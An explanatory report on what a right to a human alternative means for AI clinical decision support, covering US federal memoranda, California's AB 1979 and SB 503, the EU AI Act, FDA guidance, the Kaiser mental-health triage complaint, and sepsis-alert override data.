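# Human override and fallback in AI-assisted clinical decisions: what a right to a human alternative requires

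## What a right to a human alternative covers

Hospitals and clinics use AI to help decide what is wrong with a patient, who needs attention first and what treatment to give. Software that gives clinicians such a prediction, classification or recommendation is usually called a clinical decision support system. Institutions that install these systems tend to promise that a human keeps the final say. American policy calls that promise the "human alternative", a phrase from the fifth principle of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper on protecting the public from harm by automated systems. In a hospital, the phrase covers at least three things: a clinician's power to reject what the software recommends, a patient's claim to deal with a person, and the institution's duty to keep people ready to take over.

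Doctors have taken up AI quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran from mid-January to early February, 72% of physicians reported using at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives a figure of 81%, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, so 72% is the better measure of use.

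Even the 72% figure is uncertain, because doctors reported on themselves and nobody checked what their hospitals had installed. The list of applications they could select also grew from 15 to 17 between 2024 and 2026, though two more options can hardly explain a near doubling since 2023.

Much of this use is paperwork and reading. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care (39% of physicians), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. That share may already be out of date, because 45% of doctors who thought diagnostic help was relevant to their work were using it or expected to start within the year.

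### Where AI enters a clinical decision

AI can affect a patient's care through alerts. The software monitors vital signs and laboratory results and raises a warning when the pattern looks dangerous. A sepsis alert, for example, warns a nurse that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and the nurse decides whether to act on it. The absence of an alert can also affect care, because a nurse who has come to rely on the software may look less closely at a patient who has not set it off.

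The US Department of Veterans Affairs sorts the veterans it treats by risk, using a set of statistical models called the Care Assessment Needs score. The models are logistic regressions, a standard formula that turns facts about a patient into a probability. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), a history of the rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote for federal agencies' use of AI, cites the score as an example of a technically simple system with a high impact. A ranking of this kind can determine which patients get a phone call first, before any clinician has opened their individual charts, so there is no obvious moment when anyone could disagree with it.

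When software drafts a care plan or proposes a diagnosis, it is fairly clear when a clinician can override it, because the clinician edits the text and signs it. A clinician who disagrees has to rewrite the draft, which takes longer than signing it.

Some systems act without a clinician. An automated insulin pump, for example, reads a glucose sensor and changes the dose many times a day, too often for a doctor to approve each change. Human control has to come earlier, when a clinician sets the limits, or later, when someone reviews the record or switches the device off. OMB accepted in a footnote to *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a safety mechanism may have to act at once to prevent harm, with no time for human approval. OMB still required agencies to work out who would oversee such a system and answer for it.

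### Three claims in one phrase

An override is a clinician's decision that goes against the system's output. The power to override is a claim that clinicians have on their employer. The software or the hospital's rules may prevent an override, or clinicians may hold back because they expect punishment. Senator Ed Markey described both obstacles when he introduced a Right to Override Act in the US Senate. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, he spoke of nurses who need permission from a supervisor "three floors away" before they can override the software, and of health workers whose employers sanction them for departing from an algorithm. His account is poor evidence of how often this happens, since he was promoting his own bill, but the two obstacles call for different remedies.

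The right to a human alternative takes two forms, which are easily confused. A patient may opt out beforehand by asking for human-only care, meaning care in which a specified AI tool plays no part. Or the patient may accept the tool and later appeal by asking a person to reconsider the result. An institution that offers only an appeal has not offered an opt-out, because the tool has already been used by the time the patient appeals.

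Fallback is the human service that takes over when an AI tool fails, the hospital withdraws it, or a patient refuses it. It depends mostly on staffing, because someone who can do the work without AI has to be on shift whether or not any patient has asked. The patient's right to opt out also depends on this staffing, since a right to have a radiologist read a scan without AI is of little use on a night when no radiologist is available.

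One case in the Blueprint shows that access to humans does not guarantee a usable override or a working fallback. A patient went without pain medication because her hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation herself, the doctors were "afraid to override the system", according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and she got no relief. Their fear suggests that they could have overridden the software but did not feel safe doing so, and no working fallback got her treated on the correct history. The Office's two-sentence account identifies neither the hospital nor the product, so part of this reading is inference. The software may not have been AI, but the same failure could happen with or without it.

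Conversely, a hospital could let every doctor dismiss any alert with one click but have no way to exclude a patient from the scoring and no staff who remember how to run the ward list by hand.

### What counts as a human decision

Having a person present does not guarantee a human decision, partly because of automation bias. OMB defined this as a propensity to favour an automated system's suggestions inordinately and to ignore, or fail to look for, contrary information from other sources. In a clinic, this can mean accepting a recommendation despite evidence against it, or missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Experiments have measured the effect in clinicians. Even careful ones can be affected, because people learn to trust a tool that is right most of the time.

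Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different decision. A doctor with forty scans to clear before lunch may have the authority but not the time, while Markey's nurse may lack only the authority. On skill, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted everyone who interprets an automated system's outputs to have regular training, including training against automation bias. American medicine falls short of that. In the American Medical Association's survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source, and only 11% of those who had received some said they had received a lot.

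The human reviewer also needs the authority to fix more than the single decision. Under the Blueprint, when a reviewer overturns an automated result, the institution should enter the new decision throughout the system, undo the consequences of the old one and guard against a repeat. In the pain-medication case, if a braver doctor had written one prescription but left the dog's history in the file, the patient would have been refused again at her next visit.

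The third term, the standard of care, is the level of care that the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same situation. Courts apply it in malpractice cases whether the clinician followed the software or rejected it, so a doctor who is thinking of overriding has to consider how that choice will look if the patient does badly. Liability evidently concerns physicians. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank the regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, clear liability frameworks ranked highest, with 31% putting them first.

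### The fifth principle and what became of it

The Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint in October 2022, after a year of public consultation. Four of its five principles cover safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, and notice and explanation. The fifth is "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". Broadly, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human "where appropriate", and should have quick access to a person who can put things right when the system fails, makes an error or produces a result they want to contest.

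The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for more in health care because it counted health among the "sensitive domains", along with criminal justice, employment and education. It said automated systems should not intervene directly in medical care "without human consideration". Where a system is critical to health care, the human fallback should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. Nobody should assume that a system validated at one site will work at another. Institutions should also publish figures on how many people ask for human consideration, their average and longest waits, and who chooses the human alternative.

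Even on paper, patients had no unconditional right to care without AI, because "where appropriate" depends on what people can reasonably expect in a given context. The Office addressed its principles to the public affected by automated systems, and clinicians appear in them as people to train and as the humans who provide human consideration. Clinicians' power to override is implied, since human consideration is pointless if the human cannot change anything, but the Office did not set it out as a right.

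The Office acknowledged that people make mistakes and that a human alternative "will not always have the right answer", but argued that it serves as a check on the system. This modest argument leaves open what to do when the human service is measurably worse than the software.

The Blueprint's opening disclaimer describes the document as "non-binding" and says that it is neither government policy nor the source of a legal right. It also says that automated health diagnostic systems would probably need their own guidance.

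The principle was binding on federal agencies for a while. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told OMB to write minimum practices for agencies' use of AI, drawing on the Blueprint among other sources. OMB issued them in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. For AI that affected people's rights, OMB required agencies to give individuals a convenient way to opt out "in favor of a human alternative", and to give anyone contesting a harmful result timely human consideration through "a fallback and escalation system". Both duties applied only where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out by showing that the human alternative would be less fair, or that offering it would impose undue hardship on the agency. The fairness waiver was one answer to the problem that the Blueprint had left open. DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, listed human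 oversight of AI that supports critical diagnostic decisions in the federal health system among the safeguards due by December 1, 2024.

Friedler and Selbst point out that the memorandum's rules for rights-impacting AI applied only where the output served as a "principal basis" for a decision, whereas the Blueprint covered any system with the potential to affect people meaningfully. An agency could therefore have argued that the memorandum's rules did not apply to a risk score that merely informs a doctor.

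President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The Conference Board, a business research group, judged in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* that the Blueprint itself was "likely no longer operative". In April, OMB's new director replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must still test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, train its operators, and stop using any system that falls short of the minimum practices. They must also still offer timely human review and a chance to appeal. The new memorandum drops the opt-out and the duty to notify people who suffer an adverse decision.

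Friedler and Selbst read the two deletions as a move away from individual rights and towards managing aggregate risk. Friedler has a stake in the comparison because she helped to write the Blueprint and contributed to the 2024 memorandum. She and Selbst acknowledge that the new text is much shorter and that the reason for some cuts is hard to know. The omissions themselves are not in doubt, since the law firm Covington lists the same two in *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025).

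The federal rules still provide for human review of high-impact decisions made with AI in veterans' hospitals, but they no longer require those hospitals to offer patients care without the tool. Neither memorandum ever applied to private hospitals, so their duties must come from other law, including state legislation such as AB 1979.

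## Which legal duties apply to the hospital or clinic

AB 1979 requires California's hospitals and clinics, including private ones, to keep clinicians free to disagree with decision support software. Assembly member Mia Bonta wrote the bill, the California Nurses Association sponsored it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sheppard.

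### What AB 1979 requires

GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the final text, which applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. They must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. This duty covers only providers acting within their scope of practice, so it protects a nurse's judgment only on matters that nurses may decide.

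The Legislature did not define reasonable steps. The law sets no minimum time per case and does not require training or a record of overrides. It also does not stop a hospital from punishing a clinician who overrides the AI. A separate bill, AB 2575, would have prevented that, but Newsom vetoed it.

AB 1979 also contains two bans, which are firmer because they are not limited to "reasonable steps". An institution may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional. It also may not use AI to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in performing such a function, so a hospital could not have a clerk carry out a nurse's assessment by following an app's prompts. Trainees working towards a licence may use AI tools under supervision.

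For doctors, the ban on independent performance partly repeats older law. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in the state, so software was already barred from diagnosing or treating patients on its own. AB 1979 adds an explicit prohibition on the institution that deploys the software, and also covers the other licensed health professions.

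It is unclear what the bans will change. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language account of Mercury News reporting, lists ordering tests and prescribing among the tasks that AI may not perform alone. But when reporters asked for a current hospital practice that the law would prohibit, neither Bonta's spokesperson nor the nurses' association gave one.

The exemptions cover documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as reminders, notices that a record has changed, and help with finding information. Appointment booking, patient education and payment processing also fall outside the definition of decision support, but only to the extent that they don't require a licence. Software that offers a patient the next free slot is therefore exempt, but software that determines how urgently the patient needs it probably is not, because the definition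 includes AI that aids decisions about the "timing of care". A drafted care plan is documentation in one sense, but it involves professional judgment, so a hospital could not safely rely on the exemption.

AB 1979 provides little enforcement against institutions and sets no fine for hospitals. The Medical Board of California and its osteopathic counterpart have jurisdiction over physicians who violate the law. If a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence, the relevant licensing board may seek an injunction or restraining order. Other agencies keep their existing powers.

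The July draft was stronger on this point because it made hospitals and clinics subject to the enforcement provisions of the state's facility-licensing law, as shown in the bill text attached to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The enacted version omits those clauses and moves the duty from the Health and Safety Code to the Business and Professions Code. Injunctions may also be rare, since the Medical Board warned that pursuing one could bring major litigation costs.

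Some summaries make AB 1979 sound stricter than it is. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes violations as unprofessional conduct, but the law does not use that phrase. A board might still reach the same result through its general disciplinary powers.

### From "exercises judgment" to "retains the ability"

Bonta's early drafts went much further. The March 19 version would have banned AI for "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment", according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). Read literally, that would have outlawed decision support software, which is meant to help with professional judgment. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the California Medical Association, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby TechNet among the opponents.

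By April 23 the bill permitted decision support on two strict conditions. According to the Medical Board of California's May analysis, institutions had to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on the software's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output. In June, legislators changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise", as the successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show. On July 2 they deleted the "solely" rule and required institutions only to take reasonable steps to meet the remaining condition.

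Opponents objected, with some reason, that the bill's earlier wording was too rigid for tools already in wide use and failed to distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one. Staff at the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which supported the bill, also worried that earlier versions were too broad, and noted that one had banned AI from replacing "professional judgement" without defining the term. After the amendments, the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* recorded a neutral position. World Journal reported that the doctors' association also became neutral once Bonta had narrowed the wording.

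The drawback of that compromise is clearest when clinicians approve recommendations in batches. Suppose software proposes decisions on sixty prescription renewals and a doctor accepts them all with one click. Under the April draft, the clinic would have had trouble defending this, because the doctor had exercised no judgment on individual patients and the decisions rested on the output alone. Under the enacted law, the clinic can argue that the doctor was free to open any of the sixty charts and chose not to.

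That answer is plausible if the screen shows the reasons for each proposal and lets the doctor reject one without losing the rest, and if the schedule leaves time to review them. If the clinic allows ten minutes for all sixty, the doctor has ten seconds per patient, and a board could reasonably find that the doctor could not exercise judgment in practice. A board might also argue that the software was performing a licensed function independently and the doctor was only signing for it. The text of AB 1979 does not settle either argument.

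Older duties still apply to the doctor. The Medical Board of California notes that the state requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical indication before anyone prescribes. The decision must also meet the standard of care, whatever the software proposed. These duties fall on the individual who approved the decision, while the "solely" rule would have applied to the employer who designed the work.

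### SB 503 on bias and monitoring

Newsom signed SB 503 on the same day as AB 1979, and Holland & Knight report that both take effect on January 1, 2027. The two laws define clinical decision support the same way. SB 503 concerns "biased impacts", meaning adverse effects on a person's access to care, quality of care or outcomes because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), divides duties between developers and deployers. A hospital or clinic that uses the software counts as a deployer. Both developers and deployers must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased impacts. The hospital or clinic must then monitor those systems regularly and take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to reduce the risk.

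Developers must also provide documents about any system identified in this way. These must describe the training data, including how well it represents different groups where that information exists, and how the developer evaluated the system's performance and limitations. They must also explain how to use and monitor the system. The developer must supply the documents at the first sale or on request, whichever comes first, and again after material updates. A reviewer who knows that a skin-cancer classifier was trained mostly on images of pale skin has reason to check a negative result for a dark-skinned patient more carefully. But the law does not require the hospital to pass this information on to the reviewer, so a careful hospital would have to arrange that itself.

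SB 503's monitoring duty has a large gap. It would not clearly apply to a sepsis model that misses a third of cases in every group, because no patient would be harmed on the basis of a protected characteristic. The hospital also does not have to measure how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes. SB 503 has no penalty clause of its own, but complying with it is not a defence to a claim of unlawful discrimination.

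### Testing AB 1979 on Kaiser's screening tool

A complaint about Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system that combines an insurance plan with hospitals and medical practices, shows the limits of AB 1979. On July 20, 2026, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) wrote to California's Department of Managed Health Care and the US Department of Labor about Kaiser's "E-Visit" for anxiety and depression. The union alleges that the tool has been sorting patients in Northern California since 2023 with no licensed clinician overseeing it.

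Patients answer fifteen multiple-choice questions. Eight come from the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, and seven from the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire. Kaiser leaves out the PHQ-9 item about thoughts of death or self-harm. Instead, on the opening page, it tells patients who are having thoughts of harming themselves to call their local mental health clinic. According to the union, under the old system a licensed therapist spent ten to fifteen minutes on the phone with each new patient, screened for self-harm and could hear how the patient sounded.

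The union documented four completed questionnaires at different levels of severity to show that no one reviews the answers before a referral is made. One questionnaire with moderate scores for depression (14) and anxiety (13) led to a recommendation of virtual therapy. Timestamps on the screenshots show that the referrals came within seconds of the last answer.

Kaiser denies the central allegation. Its spokesperson told CalMatters that the tool does not use AI for diagnosis, clinical decisions or judging medical necessity, and that licensed professionals still make the clinical decisions (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026). Kaiser also described the tool as an additional path to care, with a phone number for reaching a person. In a longer reply, Kaiser added that therapists and union representatives had helped develop the tool and that members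 wait an average of six days for a non-urgent appointment (Becker's Hospital Review, *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*).

Neither side has proved its case. The union represents the therapists whose triage work has shrunk, and it has been in contract talks with Kaiser for more than a year. Its screenshots are good evidence that the referral is automatic, but they don't show whether a clinician checks the answers later. Kaiser has not explained the technology. It said in a 2025 blog post that a health care professional reviews e-visit answers and that members get a response within four hours. That is hard to reconcile with a referral in seconds, unless the review happens afterwards. The post covered e-visits for about thirty health concerns, so it may not describe this one accurately. The Department of Managed Health Care is investigating.

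AB 1979 was not in force when the union complained, and the union relied on existing law, including a rule that algorithms and other software may not supplant a provider's decisions. If the same tool is still running in January 2027, the union would first have to show that a facility, clinic or practice was using it, because AB 1979 binds those entities and the union's complaint named Kaiser Foundation Health Plan.

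The next obstacle would be that both bans cover only tools that include AI, and the definition of AI requires a system that can "infer" from its input how to generate outputs. A program that adds up fifteen answers and compares the total with a fixed threshold may not qualify. The union's president told Becker's Hospital Review that the practice is illegal whether or not the tool is AI. That may be right under the older law on which the complaint rests, but AB 1979 would help little if the tool is a plain scoring rule.

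If the tool is AI, the case depends on whether recommending virtual therapy, a class or a self-care app requires a licence. The union regards it as triage, which it says only licensed clinicians may perform. Kaiser's position implies that it is less than triage. The duty to preserve judgment hardly applies at this stage, because it protects a provider "in their care of a patient", and on the union's account no provider has yet seen the patient. A therapist who meets the patient two weeks later can revise the plan but cannot undo the delay. Kaiser's phone number does not change this analysis, because it lets patients bypass the tool but leaves the tool's referrals unreviewed.

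The deleted "solely" rule would have fitted the complaint much better. Under the drafts that contained it, an assessment of the patient's condition was a clinical decision, and decision support included automated scoring based on statistics or data analysis, so nobody would have had to show that the tool was AI. Another bill, SB 903, would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated triage in psychotherapy. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it was broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools.

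### The EU's division between maker and hospital

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about human oversight. It distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, here the hospital. Article 14 covers how the provider must design a high-risk system, and Article 26 covers how the hospital must use it.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider may build them into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

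Under point (a), overseers must be able to properly understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. For a chest X-ray tool, this would include knowing whether the maker validated it on children. Under point (b), they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. A warning in a manual might satisfy the letter of this point, but awareness of a bias does not remove it. Under point (c), they must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools. A score of 0.8 is of little use to a doctor who does not know whether it means an 80% chance of disease.

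Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A product that let a doctor approve a list only as a whole would be hard to reconcile with that wording. Under point (e), the overseer must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. This matters most for devices that act without waiting for a clinician, such as the insulin pump.

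Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with the necessary support. On a natural reading, the Act requires the same overseer to have both competence and authority, so it would not be enough for a bedside nurse to have the competence and a supervisor elsewhere to have the authority. The article does not explicitly list time, which meaningful review also requires. A regulator could treat time as part of "support", but hospitals keep considerable freedom to organise their own staff.

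The hospital must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk to health or safety, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It has further reporting duties after a serious incident. Before introducing a high-risk system at work, it must inform the affected staff and their representatives. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, a far clearer threat to a hospital than anything in AB 1979.

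None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to one of two dates, depending on how a system becomes high-risk. The later date, August 2, 2028, applies to AI that is, or is part of, a product covered by the EU's product-safety laws, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. Those laws include the medical device rules, which require an outside assessment for most diagnostic and treatment software, so hospitals should plan on August 2028 for most AI in medical devices.

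The duties begin on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately in its Annex III, including the triage of patients in emergency health care. A triage tool that is not a medical device would come under this earlier date, and a hospital whose tool might fit both descriptions would be safer preparing for 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but separate rules apply to those intended for public authorities. A hospital could therefore be using covered and uncovered versions of similar software at the same time.

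The rules for medical devices may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would remove medical devices from the direct scope of most high-risk duties and let device law set the requirements instead. If legislators adopt the revision, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply directly to much hospital software.

### Federal rules in the United States

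For veterans' hospitals, the main federal text is OMB's memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects a person's rights or safety. AI used in diagnosis, patient risk assessment or treatment is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies using high-impact AI must test and monitor it, train staff, offer appeals, and provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. They must also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.

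Agencies had 365 days from April 3, 2025 to put these practices in place, so veterans' hospitals should have been following them since early April 2026. However, agencies need the fail-safe only "when practicable". An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. A veterans' hospital could also try to rebut the presumption for a score that only informs a doctor.

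The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains when such software is not regulated as a medical device. Congress set four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on it.

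The FDA recommends that makers meet the last condition by describing the intended users and patients, the inputs, the logic of the algorithm in plain language, the data behind it and the validation results. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this condition because the clinician may not have time to review this information. The FDA previously expected software to offer a set of options. Under the 2026 revision, it does not intend to enforce device requirements merely because the software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

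The FDA's test concerns what the maker intends and makes possible, so a hospital should not treat a pass as a finding that its doctors do review the basis for the tool's recommendations. The test does not require hospitals to give doctors time for that review, and a tool can pass even if every user skips it. If a tool passes, the FDA has also not vetted it as a device, so the hospital has more to check itself.

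The remaining federal rule, section 92.210 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to most private hospitals. It is part of the 2024 regulations against discrimination in health care and covers health programmes that receive federal funds, including nearly every hospital that takes Medicare or Medicaid. These institutions must not discriminate on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The definition includes both automated and non-automated tools, so a paper risk chart counts, and Kaiser could not exempt its questionnaire by arguing that it is not AI.

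Since May 1, 2025, institutions have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use one of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. SB 503 is wider because it isn't limited to tools with such inputs, and a model can disadvantage a group without using race or sex as an input. Earlier health spending, for example, can stand in for race if one group has had less access to care. Section 92.210 does not require human review of individual recommendations. Overriding a biased output may be one way to reduce the risk, but the institution can choose another.

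| Rule | Who owes the duty | What they owe | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979, judgment | California health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices | Reasonable steps to preserve independent professional judgment | Licensed providers, for the benefit of their patients | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1979, bans | The same institutions | No AI that independently performs licensed functions or directs unlicensed staff in them | Patients and the public | January 1, 2027 |
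| SB 503 | The same institutions, and developers | Both identify and mitigate bias risks; institutions monitor; developers supply documents | Patients; developers owe the documents to the institutions | January 1, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people understand, disregard and stop the system | Deploying hospitals and their overseers | August 2, 2028 for most AI in medical devices; December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses |
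| AI Act, Article 26 | Deploying hospitals | Competent overseers with authority and support; monitoring; logs | Patients and staff; notices of risk go to providers and authorities | The same dates as Article 14 |
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies, including veterans' hospitals | Testing, monitoring, training, human oversight and appeals for high-impact AI | Veterans and others affected | Practices due by April 3, 2026 |
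| FDA guidance on decision support | Software makers seeking to stay outside device regulation | A basis for each recommendation that clinicians can review; non-binding advice on a statutory test | Health professionals who use the software | Current revision from January 2026 |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Federally funded health programmes | No discrimination through decision support tools; reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk | Patients | Ban from July 5, 2024; efforts from May 1, 2025 |

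## Building the override into clinical work

AB 1979 leaves hospitals to decide what options for disagreeing with the software appear on the screen, who may choose them and what happens next. Sepsis alerts are a good test of these choices because nurses and hospitals have argued publicly about the alerts, and researchers have studied what happens after they go off.

### What counts as an override

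A doctor who rejects a recommendation has overridden it. On a natural reading of Senator Markey's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a doctor who changes a recommendation, for example by halving a proposed dose, has also overridden it.

It is less clear whether ignoring an alert counts as an override. A nurse who never answers may have judged the alert wrong, or she may have been busy with another patient. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, an AI model that sends sepsis alerts to nurses in two San Diego emergency departments. Nurses closed about 5.9% of the alerts without choosing a response. A hospital that counts these as overrides may be recording decisions that nobody made. It would do better to log them separately and pass an unanswered alert to someone else after a few minutes.

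An override can also look like acceptance. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, a study of drug alerts, reports that many physicians dropped an order when the alert appeared and then entered it again. The study therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

Stopping the tool for a whole ward is a much bigger step, because it removes the correct alerts too and affects patients the objecting clinician has never seen. UC Davis Health, a university hospital system in California, dropped the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, after a pilot of about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over the hospital's existing monitors. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American (*AI enters the exam room*, 2026) that the alerts were vague and often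 didn't lead to anything.

Under Markey's bill, clinicians could raise such problems through a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, meeting at least quarterly. That schedule is too slow if a faulty update starts flagging every patient on a Saturday night, so a hospital also needs someone on each shift with the authority to switch the tool off.

### How many alerts clinicians should reject

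Suppose a sepsis model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 5% have sepsis. It flags 80% of the patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The model therefore flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 95 of the 950 without it. About 70% of its 135 alerts are false, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would reject about 70% of them.

Most of the alerts are false because so few patients have sepsis. If only 2% had it, the same model would produce 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and the share of alerts that clinicians should reject would rise to 86%.

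Some real models have done worse than the one in this example. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, on hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. When the model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic has since released a second version, which it says performs better. But newer studies of sepsis models still find that false alerts are common. Wong and colleagues tested a new model in four US health systems and found that it was better at separating sick from healthy patients but still had a low predictive value and a high alert burden. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) also found a high false-positive rate in the model they studied.

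The arithmetic is a limited guide to what clinicians should do. Nobody knows which alerts are false when they fire, and a 30% chance of a life-threatening illness can justify a blood test. A clinician might sensibly doubt the diagnosis and still order the test, so the software should let her accept one part of a sepsis protocol and decline another. A 70% override rate also does not show that clinicians rejected the false alerts. In the example, ten patients with sepsis trigger no alert, so staff need a way to start the same response for them without waiting for the software.

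Hospitals have dealt with a simpler version of this problem for decades, in prescribing software that warns doctors about allergies, risky drug combinations and wrong doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Depending on the study, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of the alerts, and reviewers who later checked the records judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

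These ranges are wide partly because the studies cover different kinds of alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, Slight and colleagues examined 24,849 drug interaction warnings in American primary care. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, although they drew the sample from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho and colleagues examined alerts about drugs and doses for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of those alerts, but only 29.4% of the 289 sampled overrides were appropriate.

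Clinicians were mostly right to dismiss one kind of warning and mostly wrong to dismiss another, so a hospital that sets one override rule for all its alerts will get some of them wrong. Poly and colleagues suggested revising the alerts themselves, starting with the kinds that clinicians usually override for good reason, such as duplicate-drug warnings. That seems a better use of effort than making bad alerts harder to dismiss.

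### Which roles may override

Beebe also gave the best-known account of a nurse who felt unable to override an AI alert, in a 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. An alert flagged one of her cancer patients for sepsis, and she was sure it was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after such an alert unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection and possible extra cost. The test was negative for sepsis.

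UC Davis disputed her description of the rules. It told the Journal that it recommends but does not require the blood test after a sepsis alert, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". A nurse who strongly disagrees with an alert should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician.

Both sides could be describing the same rule in good faith. "Contact the physician" can mean that the nurse tells him her decision or that she asks his permission, and a nurse who fears discipline will probably assume the second. The hospital should put in writing which it means, because that determines whether she may hold off on using the needle while she waits for him to call back.

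Beebe's case is weak evidence about the alert, since a negative test does not prove that testing was unreasonable. She is also a representative of the California Nurses Association, the union that sponsored AB 1979. But other nurses have reported similar restrictions. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, another union, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of those nurses, about 250 in all, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. This group is small, and a union survey cannot show how common the problem is nationally.

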